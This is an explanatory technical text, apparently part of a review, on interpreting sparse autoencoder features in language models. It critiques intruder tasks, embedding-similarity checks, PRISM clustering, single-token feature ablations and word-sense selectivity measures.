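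The task is less useful for deciding whether a feature has more than one meaning. Suppose a feature fires equally often on rivers and on lending, and an ideal rater picks the passage that has no partner. If all four activating passages concern the same subject, or if there are two of each, the intruder stands out. If the split is three to one, two passages have no partner and the rater must guess between them. The chances of these splits are 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2, so the rater would be right

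1/8 + 3/8 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 75%

of the time. A plainly polysemantic feature could therefore score above the human average. If lending accounted for only a tenth of the firings, the ideal score would be 85%.

A feature could also fire strongly on rivers and weakly on lending, so each decile would look consistent on its own. Paulo and Belrose's second task would reveal this, because it uses five passages that all activate the feature, with one from a different decile than the other four. If a feature had one meaning and was either on or off, nobody should be able to identify the odd passage. Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, found a passage from the lowest decile among four from the highest 51% of the time. When most of the passages came from low deciles, it did no better than chance, and it found a strongly activating passage among weak ones only about 13% of the time.

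Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features are not binary, have more than one meaning, or both. The lopsided result suggests that weak firings are more varied than strong ones, because a typical example is hard to pick out of a varied group. But that variety might come from second meanings, loosely related ideas or noise, and the task does not distinguish between them.

They also tried replacing the rater with a small embedding model, which was much faster but agreed less with the human scores (a correlation of 0.48, against 0.84 for the language model).

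### A census of rules

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, wanted to know how many features respond to meaning and how many to surface form. They trained several SAEs on activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, each with 65,536 features, and picked 1,000 features at random from each. For every feature, a language model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) read ten passages that strongly activated it, each from a different document. The judge did not know which SAE the feature came from or how strong the activations were. It assigned one of three levels:

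| Level | What the ten passages share |
|---|---|
| 0, no reusable rule | No rule covers at least six of them |
| 1, surface rule | One rule about form, which ignores context, is enough to explain at least eight |
| 2, semantic concept | One coherent concept or function is the best explanation for at least six |

Surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, punctuation, markup and the spelling of programming commands. A feature passed the census if it reached level 2 and no surface rule alone could explain the pattern.

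In a standard SAE, which encodes each token separately, 17.2% of the features passed, compared with 34.8% in an SAE that encodes the average activation over a stretch of 32 to 512 tokens. With samples of 1,000 features, the margin of error is about two or three percentage points, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. But a feature of the second SAE fires on a whole stretch of text, so it is poorly suited to explaining why one particular token triggered it.

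The standard SAE's low pass rate is a reason to doubt semantic labels, but it doesn't mean that the other 82.8% of features are meaningless. Some of them follow a clear surface rule, and others follow none. The treatment of names is also strict. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might fail because a name explains most of its firings, even though the one Templeton and colleagues found also fires on descriptions of the bridge in other languages.

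A pass does not show that a feature has only one meaning either, because up to four of the ten passages may be exceptions. If a feature fires equally often on rivers and on lending, ten random passages will include at least six on one of these subjects about three times out of four. The judge could then record a single concept and treat the remaining passages as exceptions. Wang and colleagues also used only strong activations, so the census does not cover meanings that appear only at lower strengths.

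### Similar scores from untrained models

A clear pattern in a feature's firings may not mean that the language model has learned the matching concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on versions of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) that had learned little or nothing. In one version, they replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept only the trained embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each token. A third version was the original model before any training.

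For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features. It then saw passages with highlighted tokens and judged from the label whether the feature had fired on them. Its scores on this task were similar for trained and random models in many settings and overlapped for the largest model, but for small models the trained version scored higher. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token in a trained model a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. A random network can therefore produce features with accurate labels, as long as each token always enters it as the same vector.

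Features from the random models help explain this result. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on the word "trainers". Its three strongest activations, 13.13, 13.06 and 13.00, are in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Another feature, from a model with random weights, fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label describes "nouns representing individuals or entities" that have authority over something, a mistake that counting its activations by token would have revealed.

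Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the shares of the feature's total activation that fall on each distinct token, the spread is the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + …)

The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and log 8 if it is spread evenly over eight. It rose in later layers of trained models and was generally lower in random models, where features with a wider spread tended to have less accurate labels. Only the trained models had features with both a wide spread and an accurate label, which is what we'd expect of a concept that many different words can express.

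Entropy measures how many tokens share a feature's activation, not how many concepts the feature has, so a feature that fires on two unrelated words has low entropy, while one for a broad concept can have high entropy. Heap and colleagues calculated it only from the passages that activated each feature most strongly, so it can miss variety among weaker activations.

Their result does not show that SAEs find nothing in trained models, as they say explicitly. Earlier, Bricken and colleagues had shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file". The other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code and similar texts, and the team could not make sense of them. If a feature fires unexpectedly on "bank", then repeated firing on that word is weak evidence of a learned concept, since even an untrained model can produce it. Firing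 on "loan", "mortgage" and "credit" as well would be stronger evidence.

### What a recurring firing establishes

A feature's activations across a corpus can show whether a firing recurs. If the rivers feature fires on "bank" in 80 of 100 loan passages from separate documents, the first firing was not a one-off. The passages must come from separate documents because the same notice or advertisement can appear thousands of times in a corpus. If the feature instead fires on none of 300 loan passages besides the first, its true firing rate in similar text is probably below 1%, and lending is very unlikely to be a second meaning of the feature.

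The fraction of passages about a subject that make a feature fire is more informative than the subject's share of the feature's firings, because the share also depends on how common the subject is in the corpus. Suppose a feature fires in half of all passages about rivers and in 1% of passages about loans. In a corpus with equal numbers of both, loans account for about 2% of the firings. In a financial news corpus with 100 loan passages for every river passage, they account for two thirds. The feature is the same in both cases, but someone who saw only its activations on the financial news might label it "loans".

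We cannot tell from the record why a firing recurs. A feature could fire on "bank" in all 80 passages because it has a second meaning, represents a broad concept or responds to the word form. Loan passages without that word can narrow the choice, but natural passages differ in many ways, so the missing word may not be what changed the activation. Interference can also recur, because a stock phrase such as "the bank approved the loan" brings the same concepts together each time, and they may push the feature over its threshold. The cause may also be earlier text rather than the token on which the feature fires.

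Even if a feature has no false triggers in the corpus, it may still be easy to write text that triggers it falsely, because such text can use combinations of words or characters that never appear there.

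## Checking similarity in embedding space

If an unexpected firing recurs, it is natural to ask what the token has in common with the feature's usual ones. Many people look for the answer in embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens or to whole texts. They compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, defines as

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

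The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. For vectors of length 1, the cosine equals the overlap that causes interference.

### Three checks with one name

"Embedding similarity" can refer to three comparisons. The token check compares the input embedding of the unexpected token (the language model's initial vector for it) with those of the tokens on which the feature usually fires. The context check uses a separate model to turn each whole passage into a single vector, its sentence embedding, and compares these vectors. The direction check compares the feature's decoder direction with token embeddings.

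| Check | What a high value suggests | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The tokens share spelling, meaning or usage, so the token itself may have triggered the feature | The trigger is in the context, or the feature has a second meaning |
| Context | The passage is about the feature's usual subject, so the label may be too narrow | A second meaning, a word-form feature or a false trigger |
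| Direction | The feature represents that word, or a concept that the word's embedding contains | The feature is not specific to that word, or its layer no longer uses the input directions |

Luisto points out that input embeddings don't depend on context. The token check therefore gives the pair "bank" and "river" the same similarity score in every sentence, so it can't explain why a feature fires on "bank" in one sentence about a loan but not in another. The SAE affects the score only through the list of usual tokens.

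### What counts as high

A cosine of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for the model. Luisto calculated the cosine for all pairs of input embeddings in 13 models. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the average was 0.27, and half of all pairs were between 0.23 and 0.30. The averages for the other models ranged from 0.02 (RoBERTa-base) to 0.53 (DistilBERT). In the models that *LLaCO* (2026) examines, the average was at most 0.03, and the average cosine between a token and its closest neighbor was 0.23 to 0.49. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore ordinary for two arbitrary tokens in the smallest GPT-2 model, but would be close to the maximum for many tokens in the models in *LLaCO*.

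*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) suggests, as a heuristic, treating a similarity as meaningful if it exceeds the average by two standard deviations. For GPT-2, this cut-off is about 0.38, based on Luisto's figures. The similarities roughly follow a normal distribution, so about 2% of pairs would pass. Since GPT-2 has some 50,000 tokens, a typical token would have over a thousand "meaningful" neighbors. It is more informative to count how many tokens are closer than the unexpected token to those the feature usually fires on.

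### Spelling, usage and meaning in one number

We can't tell from a similarity score, even an unusually high one, what two tokens share. Guha found that many of the closest pairs are variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Words with related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog", tend to have less similar embeddings. Guha speculates that they both lean towards a shared direction such as "animal" instead of towards each other.

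Similar spelling and related meaning can also produce nearly identical scores. In embeddings that *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) attributes to GPT-4, "fair" has a cosine similarity of 0.531 with "far" and 0.532 with "good". These scores don't distinguish the pair that looks alike from the pair that is related in meaning. Embeddings do contain information about spelling. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) recovered the characters of tokens from the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large.

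Two tokens can also have similar embeddings because the same tokens tend to follow them. *Probability Signature* (2025) describes a group of tokens from mathematical text ("/a", "/b", "/c" and so on) that are usually followed by "*" or ")". Their embeddings became very similar in training, except for that of "/e", which never appeared in the training text. So a token can have few close neighbors because it was rare in training.

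One token can also play several roles at once, as Zhang and Wang illustrate with "Socrates" in a syllogism. A unit that responds to it might be responding to the word itself, a person's name, the subject of a premise, a logical variable or the capital letter. A match between tokens doesn't show which of these the unit is responding to.

### Comparing passages

The context check avoids some of these problems but adds others. Paulo and Belrose tested whether passages that activate a feature are more similar to each other than to passages that do not. They took one new passage of each kind and compared its average similarity to the two groups. They also ran the test on pairs of groups that both activated the feature, but in different tenths of its activation range. These scores were close to 0.5, which is chance, even when the tenths were far apart. Only comparisons with the highest tenth scored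 higher, at 0.64 to 0.70.

They suspect that the surrounding text is much the same at every activation strength, and that most of the difference is in the activating token, which the method is not very sensitive to. The embedding model represents the passage as a whole and is unlikely to interpret the marks that highlight the token correctly. If a feature fires on a comma in a recipe and a comma in a court ruling, the two passages will look unrelated.

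A sentence embedding also reflects words that cannot have caused the firing. GPT-2 and similar models process text from left to right, so a feature's activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "the bank approved the loan", the words about lending come after "bank" and cannot affect the feature's activation there. A better test sentence would be "the loan came from the bank".

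### PRISM step by step

PRISM, the method introduced in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, uses sentence embeddings to look for several meanings in one feature or neuron. It has four steps:

1. Run excerpts of 512 tokens from a large web corpus through the language model, and calculate the feature's average activation over each excerpt. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1%.
2. Turn each excerpt into a sentence embedding.
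3. Sort the embeddings into five clusters by k-means. This method starts with five centres, assigns every excerpt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its excerpts, and repeats until the clusters settle.
4. Give a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster, with the activating words in brackets, and ask it for a label.

The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of the five labels. Despite the name, a low score means the labels differ and the feature is probably polysemantic.

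A second score measures how accurate the labels are. Gemini writes ten texts to fit each label, and the score is the probability that one of them activates the feature more strongly than a random control text. The tests covered about 60 neurons or features per model. The last column gives the score of a single label from an earlier method.

| What the labels describe | Best of five labels | Average of five | Earlier method |
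|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five scores will usually be above 0.5 by chance. When the PRISM team gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65 and the average was 0.52. The real labels score clearly higher, so PRISM captures something about those neurons. For SAE features, the results are close to chance.

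The paper presents this as further evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than SAE features, but the scoring may partly explain the result. An SAE feature often fires on only a few tokens, and averaging over 512 tokens makes those firings hard to detect. The printed formula also counts ties as failures. Suppose a feature fires on 60% of the texts written for its label and on none of the controls. The formula gives 0.60, because the other 40% tie with the controls at zero. Counting ties as half, the usual convention, would give 0.80. If the software follows the printed formula, it penalises features for being sparse.

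Similar labels can still be wrong. The Gemma Scope features had the most similar labels of the four groups, which suggests that each has one meaning, but their labels were also the least accurate. The comparison with human judgment used only six features and one member of the team, who labeled each feature's clusters and rated how varied they were. The paper reports a high correlation between these ratings and PRISM's scores.

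### Why five clusters do not mean five meanings

K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, and PRISM always sets this number to five. Suppose points are spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with no groups. K-means with five centres will cut the line into five equal pieces. The average squared distance to the nearest centre will be 25 times smaller than with one centre, which could look like strong evidence for five groups.

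To address this, PRISM compares the clusters' labels. If all five clusters concern units of time, their labels should be similar. But the comparison doesn't help with a word-form feature. Passages containing "bank" might form clusters about lending, rivers, blood banks, food banks and portable chargers. The labels would be very different, so PRISM would rate the feature as polysemantic even though it responds to a single word.

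PRISM can also miss a real second meaning. If only ten of the 1,000 excerpts are about loans, they will probably end up in a larger cluster. PRISM gives Gemini only 20 excerpts from that cluster, and these may include none of the ten.

One way to check the clusters is to apply the same procedure to passages that contain the same words but do not fire the feature. If those passages split into similar groups, the clusters probably reflect normal variety in the text. If passages about loans form a cluster only among those that fire the feature, a second meaning is more likely. Varying the number of clusters would also help, but the PRISM paper leaves that for future work.

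### The tokens nearest to a random vector

The direction check can mislead for a similar reason, since every direction has some nearest tokens. In an informal test on GPT-2 Large, the tokens nearest to one random vector included "1900", "female", "alt" and "lvl". Most random vectors gave lists like this, with no clear theme, but roughly one in five had several related tokens nearby. One list contained "determines", "distinguishes", "emphasizes" and "consists". A short list of related words is therefore weak evidence that a decoder direction represents what they share.

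The size of the cosine is more useful than the list of nearest tokens alone. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√1280, or 0.03, with any given token. The highest of 50,000 such values would be about 0.12. A list of nearest tokens with cosines of around 0.1 could therefore easily be an accident, but one with cosines of 0.6 could not.

### Features for a single token

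Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, apply the direction check on a large scale, to 3.9 million features from six language models. They look at the 20 strongest activating tokens for each feature and calculate two numbers. If v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations, then

gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

Purity is the share of the 20 places that one word and its variants occupy. Cho and colleagues call a feature single-token if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6 and its top token is a whole word. In GPT-2 Small, 364 of 294,912 features qualified, and 91% of them were in the first layer. One fires on "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". Another fires on "Parks" and "parking" but also on "Recreation", so even these features aren't always limited to one word.

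They then calculated the cosine similarity between each feature's decoder direction and the input embedding of its top token. The average was 0.67 for single-token features and 0.39 for the rest, which they call polysemantic. They also used the logit lens, a method that compares a direction with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. The output token whose score the decoder direction raises most matched the feature's top activating token for 89% of single-token features and 12% of the others.

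These differences are large, but they concern how closely a feature is tied to one word. The "polysemantic" group includes every feature that fails the single-token test, whether or not it responds to unrelated concepts. A feature for bridges in general or for Arabic script would be in this group.

The polysemantic group even contains features specific to one token. In GPT-2 Small, 4,227 features pass the gap and purity tests, but 3,863 of them fail the whole-word rule and therefore count as polysemantic. The gap test may exclude other single-token features. If repeated occurrences of a word are counted separately, as the purity of 1.00 for one "follow" feature suggests, a feature that fires equally strongly on every occurrence has a gap near 0. The "trainers" feature that Heap and colleagues found has top activations of 13.13 and 13.06, a gap of 0.005, so it would fail the test because its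 activations are too consistent.

The value of 0.39 needs a baseline too. It probably comes from GPT-2 Small, the model on which Cho and colleagues validated their groups. If the average cosine between that model's token embeddings is 0.27, the embeddings share a common direction. A vector pointing in that direction has an average cosine of √0.27, or 0.52, with a token embedding, although it carries no information about which token is present. Part of the 0.39 could come from this common direction. We don't know how much, because an SAE can put the shared part of its inputs in the constants c and leave it out of its features. Subtracting the average embedding before calculating the cosines would show how much.

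### What happens when single-token features are removed

Cho and colleagues also tested whether single-token features affect the model's output. They selected these features using the direction check itself. A feature qualified if its highest cosine similarity with a token embedding was above 0.2 and the gap between its highest and second-highest similarities was larger than for 99% of the layer's features.

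At every position where such a feature fired, they subtracted its activation times its decoder direction from the residual stream and let the model continue. They recorded the change in the logit of the feature's token, which is the model's raw score for that token coming next. For comparison, they also removed other features of the same SAE that had similar activations.

The main experiment covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE family. In 178 of those layers, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls. LlamaScope is the counterpart of GemmaScope for Meta's Llama models. BatchTopK SAEs limit how many features can be active across a batch of tokens.

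| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Layers where removal disrupted a later layer | Features whose token roughly kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
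| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

The last column is the share of features for which the token's rank, read from the same layer with the logit lens, was at most twice its earlier value. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are locally redundant, meaning other features make up for a missing one.

That conclusion depends on the measure. The median drop in the logit was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.37, which lowers the token's odds by about 31% if nothing else changes. In the other six combinations, the median drop was between 0.002 and 0.03, which lowers the odds by at most about 3%. So the single-token features of Llama-3.1-8B look redundant by rank in their own layer but matter most for the model's final output. Because the other medians are so small, a significant result for a layer needn't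 mean that a typical feature has a noticeable effect.

The effect of removing features also depends on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, removing features from the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 to 30 times more than removing them from the first quarter, though early removals disrupted later layers more. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the largest average drop was in the second layer (1.83), and the drop near the end was only about 0.3.

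Different SAEs for the same model can also give different results. For the token "al" in one late layer of Gemma-2-2B, the drop was 0.38 with GemmaScope and 2.72 with BatchTopK. The activation function does not seem to explain such differences. BatchTopK features had larger effects than GemmaScope features for the same tokens, but in a more controlled comparison, GemmaScope's activation function outperformed a close relative of BatchTopK. Cho and colleagues suspect that other parts of the training are responsible, and they recommend repeating causal tests whenever the SAE changes.

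A high cosine does not by itself predict these effects. Across 2,950 control features removed from Gemma-2-2B, the cosine had a correlation of −0.02 with the change in the logit. Single-token features had larger effects than the best-aligned controls in eight of nine comparisons. However, few controls had cosines as high as the single-token features, and the four Llama layers tested typically had none. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of alignment from the effects of other properties.

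The experiment provides little direct evidence about an unexpected firing. Cho and colleagues averaged over all the positions where a feature fired and measured only the score of its own token. A feature for "bank" could pass this test even if one in a hundred of its firings were false triggers.

### Why the checks cannot settle "bank"

Input embeddings become a poorer guide in deeper layers, as activations incorporate more of the context. In GPT-2 Small, Cho and colleagues found that 87% of first-layer features had no close match in the second layer, and that features aligned less with token embeddings as depth increased. The input embedding of "bank" contains information about rivers, but in a deep layer, the activation on "bank" after "the loan came from the" may contain hardly any.

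Even in an early layer, the checks can give the same results for a word-form feature and a false trigger. Suppose the input embedding of "bank" is a sum of three directions at right angles: the word form with weight ⅔, rivers with weight ⅔ and lending with weight ⅓. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the embedding has length 1. A feature that points along the word-form direction has a cosine of 0.67 with "bank", and so does a feature that points along the rivers direction.

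The two features can still behave differently. With a threshold of 0.5, the word-form feature fires on "bank" in any sentence. The rivers feature might have a threshold of 0.7, so "bank" alone does not make it fire. In "the loan came from the bank", interference from the earlier words could add another 0.05 and produce a false trigger. In "the cheque came from the bank", the earlier words might add nothing, and the feature would not fire.

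The three checks give the same results in both cases. The direction check gives 0.67. The similarity between "bank" and "river" in the token check doesn't depend on the feature's direction or threshold. The context check shows that the loan sentence is unlike passages about rivers. To distinguish the two features, we have to run sentences through the model and see where each feature fires.

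## Separating word form from word meaning in controlled experiments

The sentences for such a test have to vary a word and its meaning separately, because in ordinary text the two usually change together. Ait Hou and Hwa built a set of this kind for 407 polysemous English words, using a 2×2 design:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" and "bank", both a lender | "bank" as a lender and "bank" as a river's edge |
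| **Different word** | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" as a lender and "kick" |

The sentences come from SemCor, a collection of 1960s American texts in which annotators labeled words with their senses from WordNet, a dictionary database. Ait Hou and Hwa chose two senses for each word, with an average of 10.3 sentences per sense. Only 251 of the words had a synonym that occurred often enough to use.

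They ran the sentences through nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activations on the target word. Most of their measurements are of neurons in the MLPs, the parts of a model that process each token separately, but a smaller experiment looks at SAE features.

### The lexical contribution ratio

Let B be the average cosine similarity of the activations when both word and meaning match, W when only the word matches, M when only the meaning matches, and N when neither does. The lexical contribution ratio is

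R = (W − M) / (B − N)

Suppose B is 0.60, W is 0.50, M is 0.30 and N is 0.20. Then R is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. If the two effects are additive, a shared word contributes 0.30 and a shared meaning 0.10, so word form accounts for three quarters of their combined effect, not half. R is 0 when word and meaning contribute equally, and 1 when meaning contributes nothing. Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether the effects are additive and found only a small interaction between them.

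In all nine models, a shared word produced more similarity than a shared meaning. For LLaMA-2-70B, the largest, W was 0.117 and M was 0.076. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so a shared word produced about 6.5 times as much similarity as a shared meaning in the first layer and 1.8 times as much in the last. A shared word also produced more similarity than a shared meaning for 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia, where GPT-2's R was higher and fell from 0.98 to 0.57.

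The comparison probably favours word form somewhat, because a synonym rarely has exactly the same meaning, which lowers M, while two occurrences of "bank" are the same word. The "different" meanings may also be closer than intended, since 62% of the words are verbs. WordNet divides verbs among many small hierarchies, so two related senses of a verb can receive a low WordNet similarity score. In GPT-2, changing the sense of a noun lowered the similarity more than changing the sense of a verb, which is consistent with the verb senses being less distinct. Ait Hou and Hwa attribute this difference to stronger word-form effects in nouns, but the word is the same on both sides of the comparison, so the difference must come from meaning or context.

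Seven of the nine models also process text from left to right. If "bank" comes early in both sentences, such a model may not yet have any context that distinguishes the senses. Ait Hou and Hwa found no significant relation between R and the word's position, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result. But BERT and ELECTRA, which use the words on both sides, had a lower R than GPT-2 in nearly every layer.

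### Comparison with the input embedding

A word's input embedding is the same in every sentence, so some word-form effect is inevitable. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore calculated R for the embeddings alone. If we ignore inflected forms, B and W are then both 1, and the ratio becomes

R = (1 − M) / (1 − N)

It is below 1 only because synonyms have more similar embeddings than unrelated words do. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude from this baseline that the models amplify the word-form effect instead of merely inheriting it. Their figures support this only for the first layer, and only for models that read from left to right:

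| Model | Embeddings | First layer | A later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.629 (second) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.700 (second) |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.516 (sixth) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.406 (sixth) |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.566 (second) |
| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.528 (second) |

R will decline in much this way if the embedding's share of the residual stream shrinks with depth. Word form clearly affects the activations at all depths, but most of the effect could come from what remains of the input embedding.

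### Features that do not separate senses

To classify individual neurons and features, Ait Hou and Hwa define a Sense Selectivity Index:

SSI = |μ₁ − μ₂| / σ

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for the two senses of a word, and σ is the pooled standard deviation within each sense. Suppose a feature averages 4.0 on "bank" as a lender and 3.4 on "bank" as a river's edge, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Its SSI is 0.6/1.5, or 0.4. They call a unit sense-blind if its SSI is below 0.5 and sense-selective if it is above 2. If activations are normally distributed, an SSI of 0.5 means that a random sentence with the preferred sense activates the unit more than one with the other sense 64% of the time. At an SSI of 2, this rises to 92%.

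In every layer, fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective. But the cut-off of 2 is very strict, since statisticians conventionally call a difference of 0.8 large. Many neurons with differences between 0.8 and 2 may still distinguish senses fairly well.

For SAEs, Ait Hou and Hwa counted a feature as active for a word if it fired on more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. Sense-blind features had to fire for both senses as well as have an SSI below 0.5. The results for two GPT-2 SAEs, with layers numbered from 0, were:

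| Layer | Active features per word, 32k SAE | Sense-blind, 32k SAE | Active features per word, 128k SAE | Sense-blind, 128k SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 31.7% | 31.5 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 29.1% | 26.4 | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 24.1% | 20.0 | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 17.7% | 15.2 | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 28.9% | 15.2 | 25.9% |

When SAEs for Pythia-410M are included, 18% to 36% of the features that fire on a given polysemous word were sense-blind. An SAE with four times as many features had about the same share, slightly higher in four of the five layers. If the features were sense-blind only because the smaller SAE had too little room for separate senses, we'd expect the larger one to have a lower share.

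However, we can't reliably classify any one feature. With n sentences per sense, the standard error of an SSI near zero (before taking the absolute value) is about √(2/n), which is 0.45 for ten sentences. A feature with no true difference between the senses would therefore score above 0.5 about a quarter of the time, and a feature with a true difference of 0.8 would score below 0.5 about as often. The standard error would fall to 0.2 with 50 sentences per sense and to 0.1 with 200. We can't correct the 18–36% for these errors without knowing how the true differences are distributed.

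### Sense-blind does not mean word form

A feature that responds to nouns, or to words near the start of a sentence, will usually fire equally on both senses of "bank". It is sense-blind even though it isn't specific to the word "bank". A word-form feature must also fire less on other words, which the SAE experiment did not require.

Ait Hou and Hwa ranked neurons by how steadily each one activated on a word and how much it favoured that word over others, without considering the word's senses. They call the top neurons form detectors. In GPT-2, 67.3% of form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. This fits the idea that they respond to word form, but we'd need the same percentages for all neurons to know whether form detectors are unusual. With ten sentences per sense, about 74% of neurons with no real difference between senses would score below 0.5.

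The same problem affects feature 5132, which is sense-blind for 232 of the words but fires on nearly half of all inputs. If a feature ignored both form and meaning and fired often enough on every word, it would be sense-blind for about 300 of the 407 words by chance. Word form therefore isn't needed to explain the observed 232. Those words also have no obvious spelling pattern in common.

Features that fire this often can still have a function. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the directions of these dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, the new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of as many ordinary features did not have this effect, so dense features seem to reflect something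 in the model itself.

Some of the dense features track a token's position in the sentence or paragraph. Others track its part of speech, the model's uncertainty about the next token, or the first letter of tokens the model might write next. Feature 5132 could track any of these. Comparing its activation with token position and part of speech would be a reasonable first test.

Sun and colleagues also found dense features that seem to represent different concepts in different texts. One pair tracked facts about casinos and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model with such pairs and asked a language model which of the two features' examples the output resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the answer was unclear only 2–5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% of the time when they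 came from other texts. A feature like this would look polysemantic across a corpus, although it may have one consistent role, such as marking the current topic. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out that such features represent a general property that is hard to describe.

### Probing, ablation and correction

Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether sense-blind neurons lack information about meaning. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a word's sense from a group of neurons. The probes were right 91.1% of the time with sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with random neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind neurons. Probes identified the word itself about 85% of the time with all three groups.

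A score of 41.9% is surprisingly low for a choice between two senses, and the method may explain it. Each probe trained on all the sentences but one, then predicted the sense in the one left out. Sense-blind neurons have almost the same average activation for both senses. Leaving out a sentence with an unusually high activation lowers the training average for its sense, so the probe tends to assign the sentence to the other sense. If the neurons were selected using the same sentences, this effect would push the sense-blind neurons' score below 50%, and the selection would inflate the sense-selective neurons' score.

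On the Wikipedia sentences, the gap was much smaller. Sense-blind neurons reached 83.6% in GPT-2, compared with 88.3% for all neurons and 89.8% for the quarter that best separated the senses. Uneven numbers of sentences per sense could raise all three scores, but weak differences also add up across neurons. A hundred independent neurons with an SSI of 0.4 each would have a combined SSI of 0.4 × √100, or 4. A model may therefore still distinguish two senses even if many of its individual neurons don't.

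For the ablation test, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 neurons from each group with their averages over the dataset. They then measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The averages over 53 words in GPT-2 were:

| Neurons removed | Change on sense-A sentences | Change on sense-B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
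| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

They report that removing sense-selective neurons had an effect 6.6 times as specific to one sense as removing sense-blind neurons. Most of that difference comes from sense B, where the result is clear. The result for sense A is less clear, because removing random neurons changed perplexity on the same sentences by more than removing sense-selective neurons did, though in the opposite direction. In a separate test, removing sense-selective neurons lowered GPT-2's accuracy at telling the senses apart by 8 percentage points from 73%, while removing sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1 point. These results support the idea that sense-selective neurons help the model process senses. They are weaker evidence about what sense-blind neurons do, because removing those neurons would have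 little effect on senses whether they encoded word form or something unrelated.

Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to correct for word form. After they lowered the polysemanticity scores of form detectors, 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in a middle layer were no longer flagged (10.4% on average across layers). They consider this a lower bound because they corrected for only 50 form detectors per word, but most of the flagged neurons remained flagged. The correction requires sentences labeled with word senses, so it can't be applied directly to an ordinary corpus.

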